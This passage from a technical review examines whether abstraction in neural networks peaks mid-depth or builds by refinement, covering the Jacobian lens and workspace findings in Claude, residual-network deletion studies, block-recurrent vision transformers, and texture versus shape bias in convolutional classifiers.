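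This evidence supports a rise in abstraction toward the middle of the network, but not a fall afterward. The peak in dimension marks where representations become useful, and Cheng and colleagues think later layers store and use the results, perhaps by refining them a little at a time. Every model also had a second peak near the end, which was usually smaller but in OLMo was as high as the first. Earlier, preliminary work had located the processing of meaning in the dip between two such peaks. Intrinsic dimension alone therefore can't measure abstraction.

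### How the Jacobian lens works

The most detailed support for the mid-peak view is *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, published in July 2026 by Wes Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic. They wanted to know which concepts a model represents in each layer in a form that it could put into words. The logit lens is of limited help here because it relies on every layer using the same direction for the same concept, which is roughly true in late layers but not in earlier ones.

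Their Jacobian lens first translates the activation into the directions that the final layer uses. A Jacobian is a table of sensitivities. Each entry gives the amount by which one number in the final vector changes when one number in the intermediate vector changes slightly. For each layer ℓ, the researchers computed an average table

J_ℓ = E[∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t],

where h_ℓ,t is the residual stream at layer ℓ and token position t, and h_final,t′ is the residual stream at the end of the network at position t′. The average E runs over all positions t, all positions t′ from t onwards, and a thousand samples of text. To read an activation h_ℓ, they multiplied it by this table and then applied the usual output step:

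lens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W_U · norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ)).

Here norm rescales the vector, W_U converts it into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. If J_ℓ is the identity matrix, which leaves vectors unchanged, the result is the logit lens.

Averaging over contexts separates what the model could output from what it is doing in one particular prompt. Suppose a layer represents France. Strengthening that representation might make "Paris" more likely in a prompt about capitals and "French" more likely in a prompt about languages. Over a thousand unrelated texts, these effects should largely average out, leaving a general tendency to make the model output "France" eventually. Including later positions matters for a similar reason. As Nanda points out, "basketball" is unlikely to be the very next token after "Michael Jordan" but may well appear later.

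An older alternative, the tuned lens, learns a translation for each layer that is trained to match the model's final prediction. It predicts the next token better than the Jacobian lens at every depth, but for that reason it tends to show the final answer instead of the concepts that lead to it. Through most of the network, the Jacobian lens predicts the output worse than even the logit lens. Gurnee and colleagues consider this an advantage because they were looking for intermediate concepts. In tests where they knew in advance which unspoken concept the model had to work out, the Jacobian lens recovered it more reliably than either alternative.

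One of their demonstrations illustrates the mid-peak view. They told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying the sentence "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall". When they applied the lens partway through the word "crookedly", the top tokens at intermediate layers included "fruit", "thinking" and "imagery", and "orange" came first across a range of layers. In the last few layers, the top token switched to "edly", the rest of the word the model was copying.

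### Three regions, and how they differ

Gurnee and colleagues sampled 25 evenly spaced layers and renumbered them from 0 to 100 as percentages of the network's depth, so their layer 38 is at a relative depth of 0.38. They divide the network into an early region up to about 0.38, a middle region from there to about 0.92, and a late region after that. They call the middle region a workspace, after the neuroscience theory that information becomes conscious when it enters a shared space that many brain systems can access.

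This division is based partly on using centred kernel alignment to compare the lens's directions, one for each token, between every pair of layers. The comparison showed three blocks of similar layers, with a long one in the middle. Four other statistics changed near the boundaries between these blocks.

The first measure is how often the lens's top tokens include the token the model will predict. This was near zero through most of the early region, rose slightly in the middle and rose sharply in the last few layers. The second measure is excess kurtosis, which is zero when the scores form a bell curve and high when a few tokens score far above the rest. It stayed near zero for the first third of the network, then rose, and fell at the end. The near-zero values suggest the lens was returning noise in those early layers.

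The third statistic Gurnee and colleagues measured is persistence, which is how often the same token stayed at the top of the list across nearby positions in the text, compared with positions in shuffled order. Persistence should be higher when the top token reflects the topic than when it reflects the current word. It was near chance in the early layers, peaked across the middle region and fell back towards chance in the last layers. The last statistic is the number of dimensions that the lens's directions occupy. The directions occupied a small part of the available space in the early layers, spread out at the start of the middle region and spread a little further at the end.

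Of the four measures, only kurtosis and persistence rise and then fall, as the mid-peak view predicts. The other two mark the boundaries but keep increasing up to the output. Persistence is the most relevant, because content that changes little from word to word depends on a stretch of text, so it is abstract in the sense of span.

The late boundary is the less well supported of the two. With 25 sampled layers, neighbouring measurements are about 0.04 of the network's depth apart, so only two lie beyond 0.92, and Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that the sampling makes the transitions look sharper than they are. They also set this boundary after looking at the results, and have no principled definition that separates a "workspace" representation from one that drives the output. Lad and colleagues place the shift towards prediction much earlier, around halfway through the network, though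 they studied smaller and older models.

Another of the Anthropic experiments suggests that the turn is gradual. The researchers gave the model sentences that implied something without naming it, such as a trip involving croissants and the Louvre, and asked it to name either the country or a different one. When they removed the direction for "France" between depths 0.38 and 0.54, the model could still name the country, but it became about five times as likely to output "France" when asked for a different one. Removing the same direction between 0.75 and 0.92 made "France" less likely under either instruction. The pattern held over 63 such items. In the first part of the middle region, then, the concept helped the model avoid the word when instructed to, and by the last part it mainly made the word more likely, although the lens gives the concept the same label in both places.

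### How much of the middle is abstract

The concepts that the lens picks out are only a small part of what the middle layers represent. They never accounted for more than 10 per cent of the variation in activations. Gurnee and colleagues also compared the lens's directions with features from sparse autoencoders. Excluding features that drive the next token, at most about 15 per cent aligned with the lens's directions. Those that aligned least were mainly grammatical and clerical, such as a feature that responded to the first digit of a page range in an academic citation.

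The strongest version of the mid-peak view, that every feature in the middle is more abstract than those on either side, is therefore false. It is hard to say whether the average feature is more abstract there. A feature may fail to align because its concept has no single-token name, and the lens was not designed to rank how abstract the other features are.

The small share has large effects. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, describes replacing the direction for "France" with the one for "China". The model's answers about the country's capital, language, continent and currency all changed to match. In a wider test of sixteen such questions, about countries, months, animals and numbers, the swap produced the intended answer in 76 of 192 trials, including 42 of the 48 with countries and none of the 48 with numbers. Either the model handles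 small numbers elsewhere, or the lens has the wrong directions for them.

Some evidence also suggests that this content does not depend on language. When a Chinese prompt asked for the opposite of "small", the model represented the English word "big" in its middle layers alongside the Chinese answer. Replacing "big" with "long" in those layers changed the output to the Chinese word for "long". This agrees with earlier work, cited by Lad and colleagues, that divides translation into an input space, a concept space and an output space. Nanda is more cautious, because he suspects that English and Chinese words with the same meaning have similar directions anyway, and that English tokens may rank higher because they are more common. In the middle region, the lens has also detected reasoning steps that the model did not write out, a rhyme chosen in advance and signs of goals implanted by training.

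Some information, however, seems to reach the output without passing through this stage. When the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" inside a model that had read a Spanish passage, it answered that the passage was in French and named Victor Hugo when asked for a famous author in that language. But when asked to continue the passage, it did so in fluent Spanish. The information that governed its choice of words must have taken another route, which doesn't fit a simple picture in which the whole network moves to abstract concepts and then back to concrete ones.

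### What happens to an ambiguous word

All four layer-wise statistics come from the lens, so the boundary at 0.38 might be a property of the lens and not of the model. Gurnee and colleagues addressed this with an experiment whose main measurement doesn't use the lens. They took 16 pairs of countries and 40 ordinary sentences, such as one about a sister who has always wanted to visit somewhere. In place of the country's name they put a blend of the two starting vectors,

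e = (1 − α)·e_B + α·e_A,

and varied α from 0, which is purely country B, to 1, which is purely country A. At each layer, they then measured how far the activation h(α) had moved along the line from pure B to pure A:

share = (h(α) − h(0)) · (h(1) − h(0)) / |h(1) − h(0)|².

The share is 0 at one end and 1 at the other by construction. In between, a network that just passed the blend along would give a share of α.

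In the early layers, the share changed roughly in proportion to α. From a depth of about 0.38 onwards, it stayed close to 0 or 1 and switched between them at a threshold. The change in α needed to take the share from 10 to 90 per cent, which would be 0.8 for a purely proportional response, fell steeply between depths of about 0.21 and 0.42.

A sharp average could still hide individual cases that favored neither country. To check, the researchers examined individual sentences at the most ambiguous blend for each pair of countries. Early in the network, the shares clustered around one half. In later layers they split into two groups, with some sentences favoring one country and the rest favoring the other. The part of the activation that the lens can read split first, at about half depth, when the remainder often still favored neither country.

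This is good evidence that the model begins to treat its input differently about a third of the way through. Ignoring the exact proportions of a blend is a form of invariance, and in that sense it is abstraction. But a country's name is not very abstract, and no real text contains a token halfway between two countries. The change is also spread over about a fifth of the network. More importantly, the flip remained just as sharp from a relative depth of 0.38 to the end, so the experiment supports a rise in abstraction but gives no sign of the later fall that the mid-peak view predicts.

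The lens also had some success before the boundary. It began to detect the country after only a few layers when the name was unblended, but not until a depth of 0.38 for the most ambiguous blends.

### What the lens may miss

The early layers may contain content that the model could put into words, but in a form the lens cannot read. The lens uses an average Jacobian to relate each layer to the end of the network, and this approximation may break down over so long a distance. The lens's directions are squeezed into a few dimensions in the early layers, but this fits a failure of the lens as well as it fits an absence of such content. Gurnee and colleagues leave the question open. Cheng and colleagues' results give some reason to suspect that the content appears before the lens can read it. In most of their models, the dimension peak began at a relative depth of about 0.2, along with an improvement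 in probes for grammar and meaning. However, their models were different and much older, and a probe can succeed on a layer that contains nothing the model could yet put into words.

The lens is also limited to concepts with a single-token name. "Blackmail" is more than one token for Claude, so it shows up only as "black". In the external commentary, Patrick Butlin and three other researchers on AI consciousness argue that the real set of concepts might include ones like "sheepdog" or "dog as the one acting", which the lens would miss or break up. They accept that the model has a privileged set of representations that it can report and reason with, but they are not convinced that these form a unified system. They note that a method that looks for directions with a large effect on future words will tend to find them even if each direction has its effect in a different way.

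Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, two of the neuroscientists who developed the workspace theory, objected that an early draft had not shown a sudden, all-or-none entry into the workspace. They proposed presenting an image at varying contrast and looking for a threshold. The blended-country results came later, and Dehaene and Naccache accept that in these results, ambiguity in the initial layers quickly gives way to one interpretation. They still question how closely the model's capacity limits match those of the human brain.

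Nanda's objection is the most relevant to depth. He and two students rebuilt the lens for Qwen 3.6 27B, an open-weight model with 64 layers, using 25 text samples. The layers again grouped into blocks by similarity, but much less cleanly. Nanda thought the middle looked like two or three overlapping bands, which would make four or five in the whole network. He finds the evidence for some kind of working memory overwhelming, but he is not convinced of every detail of its structure and suspects that some details will not carry over to other models.

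If he is right about the bands, the middle may contain several kinds of content in succession rather than one plateau. A preliminary finding from the same replication supports this. An unexpected line break after "the drummer boy marched in line" hints that the text is verse. At that break, the lens showed Chinese tokens meaning roughly "what does it mean", followed shortly by "song" or "poem". When the researchers added text that made the genre clear, the "what does it mean" tokens became much rarer and the genre tokens appeared earlier.

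### Evidence for a later peak, and what would refute the view

The results of Zeng and Wang's guessing game for language models, published in June 2026, fit the mid-peak view less well. The abstract geometry of the hidden context, meaning a code that carries over to other words, was strongest in the higher layers. Under the mid-peak view, it should have peaked in the middle layers and then faded, because the context is neither an input word nor the model's answer.

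A defender could reply that the "higher" layers may still belong to the middle region, which on Anthropic's account extends to 0.92 of the network's depth. This is fair, but the view excludes little if the middle takes up more than half the network, including most of its second half. A defender could also reply that the model needs the context to choose its answer, so it makes sense for the context to stay available until late. That may well be true, but then the depth at which an abstract feature peaks would depend on when the task requires it, and there would be no general peak.

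If "abstract" means far from both input and output, the view is true almost by definition, so testing it requires a different measure, such as invariance to wording or language. If invariance kept rising to the last layer, or rose and then levelled off, across many properties and models, the mid-peak view would be wrong except perhaps about the output step. Results on text embeddings are evidence against that pattern, because the tasks reward grouping texts by meaning and the last layer did worse. The size of the decline and where it begins also matter. If the decline were confined to the last layer or two, the hierarchy view would need very little change.

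The claim that abstraction rises in the early layers could also be refuted. A better readout might find the same nameable concepts in the first tenth of the network, and changing them there might have the same effects on the model's output. The supposed early region would then be an artefact of the lens. The view also links the later fall in abstraction to producing a token, so image classifiers should show little or no fall.

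## The view that layers refine a shared state in small steps

Under the refinement view, a layer's number does not indicate even roughly how much processing its content has had, whereas the hierarchy and mid-peak views both assume that it does. The refinement view became prominent around 2016, after researchers built image classifiers with more than a hundred layers and found that deleting almost any single layer had little effect. If each layer had built its features from those of the layer before, deleting one should have broken the network.

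### What follows from adding instead of replacing

In an older network such as AlexNet, each layer replaces the state it receives. In a residual network, or ResNet, each layer adds to it:

h(l+1) = h(l) + f(h(l)),

where h(l) is the state after l layers and f is the function that the next layer has learned. If f returns zero, the state passes through unchanged. Transformers use the same rule.

Information lasts much more easily in a residual network. If layer 1 of AlexNet detects an edge, layer 5 can use that edge only if layers 2, 3 and 4 each pass it on. In a residual network, the edge stays in the state by default, and layer 5 can combine it with whatever layer 4 has added. Elhage and colleagues show how to measure such connections in a transformer by multiplying the matrix that an early layer uses to add its output by the matrix that a later layer uses to take in its input. The product,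 which they call virtual weights, describes how strongly the later layer draws on the earlier one, however many layers lie between them. If layer 20 relied only on what layer 2 had added, its output would be only the third step of a computation.

Space in the stream is limited, however. Each layer's MLP typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, so after 25 layers, the neurons that have contributed to the stream outnumber its dimensions by 100 to 1. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some neurons and attention heads free up space by adding the negative of what is already there.

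Late updates tend to look small probably because the stream they are added to has grown. If every update had a length of 1 and was at right angles to all the earlier ones, then by Pythagoras' theorem the stream would have a length of √n after n updates, ignoring the starting vector. After 4 updates its length would be 2, so the next update would be 50 per cent as long as the stream. After 64 updates its length would be 8, and the next update would be only 12.5 per cent as long. Real updates vary in length and are not all at right angles, but Lawson, Farnik and colleagues (2024) confirmed in *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs* that the stream does grow with depth in trained language models.

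The same arithmetic weakens a common argument for the refinement view, that neighbouring layers have very similar states. In this example, the cosine similarity between consecutive states is √(n/(n+1)) after n updates, where 1 means they point the same way. It is 0.89 after 4 updates and 0.99 after 64, even though every layer adds something entirely new. A small update can also have a large effect if a later layer responds only to that update's direction.

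### Deleting and shuffling layers

Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016), in *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks*, tested how much residual networks depend on individual layers. They trained a 110-layer ResNet with 54 residual modules to classify small photographs, then deleted one module at a time without retraining. For comparison, they did the same with the layers of a 15-layer VGG, an older type of network without bypass connections.

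Deleting any layer of the VGG reduced its accuracy to chance. Deleting one module from the ResNet noticeably raised the error only if that module reduced the image's resolution, and even then the increase was modest. Deleting ten modules raised the error rate from about 6 per cent to around 20. The error also rose gradually as the modules were shuffled more, even though shuffling put some late operations before early ones.

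Veit and colleagues explain this by writing out the update rule in full. For two modules,

h(2) = h(0) + f₁(h(0)) + f₂(h(0) + f₁(h(0))).

In a residual network with two modules, the input can pass through both, either one or neither, which makes four paths. With 54 modules there are 2⁵⁴ paths, and deleting one module still leaves half of them. A VGG network has only one path, so deleting a layer breaks it.

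Most of these paths pass through 19 to 35 modules, but training relies mainly on shorter ones. The signal used to adjust each layer weakens with every module it passes back through, so almost all of it came from paths 5 to 17 modules long, which make up only 0.45 per cent of the total. Veit and colleagues then trained a new network using a random 23 of its 54 modules at each step, so that it learned only through short paths. Its error was 5.96 per cent, against 6.10 per cent for one trained with all 54 modules, but the difference was not statistically significant.

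They conclude that a ResNet behaves like an ensemble of fairly shallow networks. This is only an analogy, because the shallow networks can't contribute independently. Since f₂ is nonlinear, its response to h(0) + f₁(h(0)) is not the sum of its responses to the two parts. The analogy also doesn't explain how a module can still work when its input has changed.

### Successive estimates of the same features

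Greff, Srivastava and Schmidhuber (2016), in *Highway and Residual Networks learn Unrolled Iterative Estimation*, offered an explanation. Designers divide a ResNet into stages, and the resolution and number of channels change only between stages. Greff and colleagues propose that the first block of a stage makes a rough estimate of a set of features and that the remaining blocks improve it. If A is the value that a feature is converging on and a(k) is its value after block k, then

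E[a(k) − A] = 0,

meaning that each block's estimate is right on average, and the errors get smaller from block to block. Deleting a block would then leave the next one with a slightly worse version of the input it expects. Deletions would do more harm where one stage gives way to another, as Veit and colleagues found.

In a 50-layer ResNet, Greff and colleagues found that the average error was close to zero in the first three stages and that the spread of the errors shrank from block to block, but the blocks of the fourth stage gave values that were too low. This support is weaker than it may seem, because the network normalises its activations, which by itself tends to keep the average update near zero. Also, nobody can observe A directly. If the output of the stage's last block is used in its place, later blocks will tend to look more accurate simply because fewer blocks remain to change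 the output.

Pictures of individual channels are more persuasive. In *Visualizing Residual Networks*, a student project at Berkeley, Chu, Yang and Tadinada (2017) followed single channels through the three blocks of a stage in ResNet-50. Of the nine images that most activated one channel in the last stage, one showed a tandem bicycle after the first block, six after the second and all nine after the third. The students picked this example because it was striking, but some randomly chosen channels also became more selective. Others hardly changed, and one early channel had no recognisable meaning until the second block, so refinement doesn't describe every feature.

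Greff and colleagues keep the hierarchy but argue that its levels of abstraction correspond to stages rather than layers, which would give ResNet-50 four levels. They consider the claim that each layer forms its own level an unstated assumption that the hierarchy view does not need.

Jastrzębski, Arpit and colleagues (2017), in *Residual Connections Encourage Iterative Inference*, gave refinement a more precise meaning. If the updates are small, the network's final error L is approximately

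L(h(final)) ≈ L(h(i)) + Σ f(h(j)) · ∂L/∂h(j),

where the sum runs over the remaining blocks and ∂L/∂h(j) is the direction in which changing the state would increase the error fastest. Training reduces the error, so it favours updates that point away from that direction. In this sense, each block takes a small step downhill towards a better answer. The researchers measured the angle in four ResNets and found that updates pointed downhill on average in every block, and most clearly in the later ones.

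In two of the networks, however, the first few blocks made large changes to the state, up to twice its original length, and deleting the first block ruined the network's performance. Late blocks mainly corrected predictions for images that the network had been close to classifying correctly. Jastrzębski and colleagues conclude that ResNets tend to form new representations early and refine them later. But a step that reduces the error does not necessarily refine existing features, since adding a new, more abstract feature could also reduce it.

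### Watching a prediction form

For language models, the idea gained support from the logit lens. The blog post *interpreting GPT* (nostalgebraist, 2020) introduced this method using a 48-layer version of GPT-2. For the text "We train GPT-3, an aut", the prediction was "oreceptor" at middle layers and "oregressive" at later ones. After "175", an early prediction was "million". In most cases, the model's final prediction was already among the leading candidates by the middle layers, and the remaining layers adjusted the ranking.

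Nostalgebraist suggests two reasons why this works. The residual rule makes it easy for layers to keep using the same directions, and training usually penalises the squares of the model's weights, which favours many small changes over one large one. As a rough illustration, the penalty is 1 if a single layer makes a change of size 1, but only 10 × 0.01 = 0.1 if ten layers each make a change of size 0.1. If this is right, a model may spread a computation over many layers because that reduces the penalty, even if the computation has only a few real steps.

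The lens also produced results that don't look like steady refinement. In the earliest layers, its output was often nonsense. In a passage that repeated the phrase "when people say plasma", the model correctly predicted the second "plasma", but the lens ranked the word low until the very last layers. The model had kept the word in some form that the lens could not detect at that position.

The logit lens fails more badly on other models. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) reports that it gave no plausible predictions for BLOOM or GPT-Neo, and that it showed nothing interpretable before layer 21 in the 2.7-billion-parameter GPT-Neo. The tuned lens, which allows for changes in direction from layer to layer, does better, and its predictions converge smoothly on the final output.

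That is good evidence that language models improve a prediction gradually. But both lenses are used to read out only the next-token prediction, so the results don't rule out other kinds of processing. The Jacobian lens revealed concepts in the middle layers of Claude that were not candidates for the next token, and a smooth improvement in the prediction would not show when those concepts formed.

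### Do individual features persist?

If layers refine a shared state, a feature that appears at one layer should still be there several layers later. Researchers can check this by matching each sparse-autoencoder feature at one layer to the feature at another layer with the most similar direction. *Analyze Feature Flow to Enhance Interpretation and Steering in Language Models* (2025) cites 2024 work of this kind, which found that most features in the residual stream stay relatively unchanged from layer to layer. The paper also describes early features as typically simple, such as one for words that start with certain letters, and later features as more abstract and more involved in guiding behaviour. Both can be true if each layer passes on most of what it receives and the few features it adds become more abstract with depth.

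Lawson and colleagues avoided the matching problem by training a single autoencoder on all layers at once. Over 10 million tokens of text, many features were active at several layers, but for any single token, a feature was often active at only one. The researchers had expected a feature to switch on at some layer and stay on. The spread of a feature's activity over the layers, measured as variance, was about a hundred times greater across all tokens than for a single token. Translating every layer with the tuned lens before training did not change this pattern.

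These results count against simple persistence, since a feature that different tokens activate at different layers has not remained active across those layers for any of them. But the method may exaggerate how much the active features change between layers. Lawson and colleagues rescaled every state to a standard size, and the autoencoder then kept only a fixed number of features for each state, 32 in the main experiments. As the stream grows, a feature of constant strength becomes a smaller part of it and could drop out of the top 32 while remaining available to later layers. In larger models, features were active at more layers, and neighbouring states were more alike.

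### Rebuilding a vision transformer from two or three blocks

Jacobs, Fel and colleagues (2025) tested the refinement view in *Block-Recurrent Dynamics in ViTs*. They compared the states of many vision transformers layer by layer and found a few runs of neighbouring layers with similar states. Because similar states can come from different operations, they also tested whether one block of layers, applied repeatedly, could replace a whole run.

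Their block-recurrent hypothesis is that a few distinct blocks can reproduce a trained vision transformer of many layers at the same computational cost. With two blocks, for example,

h(n₁ + n₂) ≈ B₂ applied n₂ times to (B₁ applied n₁ times to h(0)).

The copy has to match the original's state after every layer, not just its final output. Otherwise, one powerful block could do all the computation while the others did nothing.

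They tested this on the 12-layer version of DINOv2, a vision transformer that many researchers use to extract general-purpose image features. An algorithm chose where to divide the layers so that the states within each block were as similar as possible. The two-block split was seven layers and five, and the three-block split was seven, three and two.

The researchers trained the copies in two stages. First, they trained each block separately on its own group of layers. The block predicted each layer's state partly from DINOv2's true state at the layer before and partly from its own earlier prediction, and the researchers gradually removed the true states until it used only its own output. They then connected the blocks and trained them together from the first layer to the last. Training the blocks on their own output was essential. A three-block copy trained only on true states scored 3.9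 per cent on a standard test with 1,000 classes of photographs, because its small errors accumulated as it ran.

A linear probe on DINOv2's final state gets 84.5 per cent on this test. The two-block copy reached 81.2 per cent and the three-block copy 83.0 per cent, which are 96 and 98 per cent of the original's score. A fourth block added almost nothing. The copies did less well at labelling every pixel of an image, where they scored 39.6 and 43.0 against the original's 47.5. Both scored below a smaller version of DINOv2, which gets 44.6, so they lost a good deal of spatial detail.

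There are two further reasons for caution. The blocks behaved slightly differently each time they ran, because each received the number of the layer it was imitating and adjusted its output accordingly, which improved accuracy by 2.5 percentage points in one comparison. In smaller experiments, untrained vision transformers were also easier to copy than trained ones, so the fact that a network can be copied this way doesn't show that it has learned to repeat an operation. However, training can strengthen the tendency, since networks that had randomly skipped layers during training had more similar layers and were easier to copy.

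The layer-swap control is more direct because it uses DINOv2 itself. Jacobs and colleagues replaced one, two or three of its layers with other layers from the same network. The model kept its accuracy when the replacements came from the same group but collapsed when they came from a different one. Layers in the same group are also closer together on average, which may account for part of the difference. Even so, the result is hard to reconcile with either extreme, because layers within a group are close to interchangeable, which a strict layer-by-layer hierarchy would not allow, but the groups do different work. Lad and colleagues swapped only neighbouring layers in language models, so their swaps could not test for such groups.

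### Vision transformers with a single block

Jacobs and colleagues copied existing networks, whereas two other studies trained vision transformers that reuse one block throughout. *Investigating Single-Block Recurrence in Vision Transformers for Image Recognition* (Byra, Olszowiec and colleagues, 2026) applies exactly the same block 12 or 24 times, with no input indicating the current step. *One Block, Multiple Depths* (Bulat, Ouali and Tzimiropoulos, 2026) keeps the attention part of the block the same but stores several versions of the MLP and blends them in proportions that depend on depth.

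| Model | Distinct blocks | Accuracy with reuse (%) | Accuracy of ordinary network (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jacobs and colleagues, copy of DINOv2 | 2 | 81.2 | 84.5 |
| The same, with one more block | 3 | 83.0 | 84.5 |
| Byra and colleagues, small | 1 | 68.1 | 78.2 |
| The same, base size | 1 | 77.9 | 78.9 |
| The same, large | 1 | 80.5 | 80.8 |
| Bulat and colleagues, small, fixed MLP | 1 | 70.6 | 79.9 |
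| The same, four blended MLPs | 1 | 78.2 | 79.9 |
| Base size, four blended MLPs | 1 | 83.0 | 82.8 |

All the scores are for the same 1,000-class test, but the training methods differ, so only comparisons within a row are fair. At base size, Byra and colleagues' single block scored within one percentage point of an ordinary network with ten times as many parameters. An image classifier of that size evidently doesn't need different weights for each layer.

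This works less well in the small models, whose states have 384 values per token instead of 768. Repeating a single block lowered their scores by about ten points. Running it for more steps made little difference, but widening the state or adding distinct blocks helped steadily. With the total still at 12 steps, two blocks reached 72.9 per cent, four reached 76.4 and six reached 78.1, almost matching the ordinary network. Bulat and colleagues recovered most of the loss by letting the MLP vary with depth. Narrow networks therefore benefit from doing different things at different depths. A wide state may leave enough room for one block to contain several operations and use whichever suits its current input.

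### Repetition can still build abstraction

Defenders of the hierarchy view can reply that a network with the same weights at every step can still do something different at each one, because the input keeps changing. For example, the zigzag function T is simple, but each time it is repeated the result becomes more complex. Similarly, one block could turn edges into textures on one pass and textures into parts of objects on the next.

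Byra and colleagues found signs of this in their model. They generated images that strongly activated the same three neurons at different steps. The images for early steps showed simple, repetitive textures, and those for later steps showed more structured patterns, much as in ordinary networks. Three neurons only illustrate the pattern, but other measurements also support it. Attention picked out the main object best around the middle steps, then got worse at this while classification kept improving.

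They also removed 60 per cent of the directions in one of the block's weight matrices. The model still classified 54 per cent of images correctly when they chose the remaining directions separately for each step, but only 23 per cent when they kept the same directions at every step. The block therefore relied on different directions at different depths.

Accuracy was low for about the first six steps and then rose sharply. This pattern doesn't rule out a rough early answer that gradually improves. The classifier was trained only on the final state, so it may have missed an answer that was already present in another form, as the logit lens does in some language models.

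DINOv2 also passes through distinct phases. Jacobs and colleagues measured how fast the direction of each token's state turned from layer to layer, and found that the rate changed abruptly at the boundaries between groups of layers. The token that summarises the image turned most sharply near the end of the network. Within the groups, the behaviour looked more like refinement: when the researchers slightly disturbed a state, later layers on average brought its direction back towards its original course. A ResNet's designers create its stages by changing the resolution, but a vision transformer keeps the same format throughout, so its design does not determine where one phase ends and the next begins.

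The strongest version of the refinement view, in which depth has no levels, therefore doesn't fit these image models. The version that Greff and colleagues proposed in 2016 fits much better. In it, a network has a few levels, and several layers refine the representation at each level. If so, a plan or goal should remain recognisable across several neighbouring layers, and deleting one of them might only make it less precise. Finding no effect from the deletion would not show that the layer had played no part.

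## Do convolutional networks assemble objects or add up local evidence?

On the hierarchy view, the late layers of an image classifier detect objects as combinations of parts. But a classifier could also label a picture "cat" by detecting enough fur, whiskers and pointed ears anywhere in the picture, without combining them. Its late layers would still respond to cats, and the class would still be easier to read with a probe at deeper layers, so most of the classic evidence fits either account.

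### Cats with elephant skin

Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, tested whether networks recognise objects by shape or by texture. They used style transfer, which repaints one picture with the surface of another, to make 1,280 images whose shape and texture came from different pictures, such as a cat with elephant skin. Ten people and four networks sorted the images into 16 categories. All four networks had classified the source pictures correctly.

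When people named one of the two conflicting categories, they chose the shape 95.9 per cent of the time. The figure was 42.9 per cent for AlexNet, 31.2 for GoogLeNet, 22.1 for ResNet-50 and 17.2 for VGG-16.

These percentages ignore every answer that matched neither category. As *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (2026) sets out, the score is

shape bias = n_s / (n_s + n_t),

where n_s and n_t count the answers that matched the shape and the texture. Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019), in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, report both parts for a ResNet-50 on these images. It named the shape 11.7 per cent of the time and the texture 48.4 per cent, which gives a shape bias of 19.5 per cent. The other 40 per cent of its answers were simply wrong.

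The preference for texture depends on the training images and is not built into the architecture. Geirhos and colleagues converted each image in ImageNet, the standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, to the style of a randomly chosen painting, so that texture no longer indicated the class. A ResNet-50 trained on these images had a shape bias of 81 per cent.

### Classifying from small patches

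Brendel and Bethge (2019), in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, built a classifier that cannot assemble objects. They replaced most of ResNet-50's 3×3 filters with 1×1 filters, which cover a single position. In the three versions of the resulting network, called BagNet, each unit depends on a window at most 9, 17 or 33 pixels wide, in an image 224 pixels wide. The network scores each window for every class and averages the scores, so a window's position in the image doesn't affect the result.

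With 33-pixel windows, the correct class was among the network's top five guesses 87.6 per cent of the time. With 17-pixel windows the figure was 80.5 per cent, about the same as AlexNet's. An ordinary ResNet-50 scored 92.9 per cent. The BagNets recognised flamingos by their beaks. They often recognised the tench, a fish, by fingers against a greenish background, because people in the photographs were holding up their catch.

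A BagNet still passes each window through many layers, so its late features can be abstract in the sense of requiring a lot of computation without being abstract in the sense of covering more than a small patch of the image. The hierarchy view treats these two senses as one.

BagNets show that local evidence is enough for most of ImageNet, but not that ordinary networks use it in the same way. To find out, Brendel and Bethge masked patches of an image one at a time and then all together. If s(x) is the score for a class, a network that only adds up local evidence should satisfy

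s(x) − s(x with all patches masked) = Σ [s(x) − s(x with only patch i masked)].

There is a good case that VGG-16 adds up local evidence, but the case is weaker for its successors. Suppose that hiding a bicycle's wheel lowers a network's "bicycle" score by 3 and hiding its saddle lowers it by 2. If the network only adds up local evidence, hiding both should lower the score by 5. If the score also depends on how the wheel and saddle fit together, the drop will usually be different. VGG-16 came close to simple addition for parts more than 30 pixels apart. It also still reached 79.4 per cent accuracy, down from 90.1, on images scrambled to preserve local patterns but destroy the layout. However, distant parts interacted more in deeper and more accurate networks, and the scrambling method does not work for ResNets.

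### Suppressing one cue at a time

In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) argue that the cue-conflict test favoured texture in networks and shape in people. The repainted surfaces carried colour and fragments of outline as well as texture. They also covered the background, so the texture category took up more of the image than the shape did. People answered by clicking on icons that showed object outlines.

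They object more broadly that a forced choice shows which cue a network follows when two conflict, not how much it needs either one in an ordinary photograph. They therefore damaged one cue at a time in 800 photographs from 16 categories. They cut each picture into a grid and shuffled the tiles, using a 3×3 grid to disrupt global shape and a 6×6 grid to disrupt local shape. They reduced texture with a filter that smooths surfaces but largely preserves edges, and removed colour by converting to greyscale. Twenty people took the same test. The table shows the percentage of original accuracy that remained after each change.

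| | 3×3 shuffle | 6×6 shuffle | Texture smoothed | Greyscale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5 | 76.3 | 97.9 | 99.9 |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2 | 27.6 | 79.5 | 92.4 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3 | 61.8 | 86.7 | 94.8 |
| ConvNeXtV2, a newer convolutional network | 94.9 | 64.7 | 92.5 | 96.9 |

Burgert and colleagues conclude that convolutional networks depend mainly on local shape, and that better training reduces this dependence. The two ResNet-50s have the same architecture, but one kept more than twice as much of its accuracy as the other after the 6×6 shuffle.

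### Why "local shape" supports neither side fully

A beak or a wheel rim is more than a texture, because its edges must have a particular arrangement. A network that detects one must have combined simpler features, as the hierarchy view predicts. But it need not have combined the beak with a neck and legs to form a bird, since BagNets, which only add up evidence from small image patches, also detect beaks.

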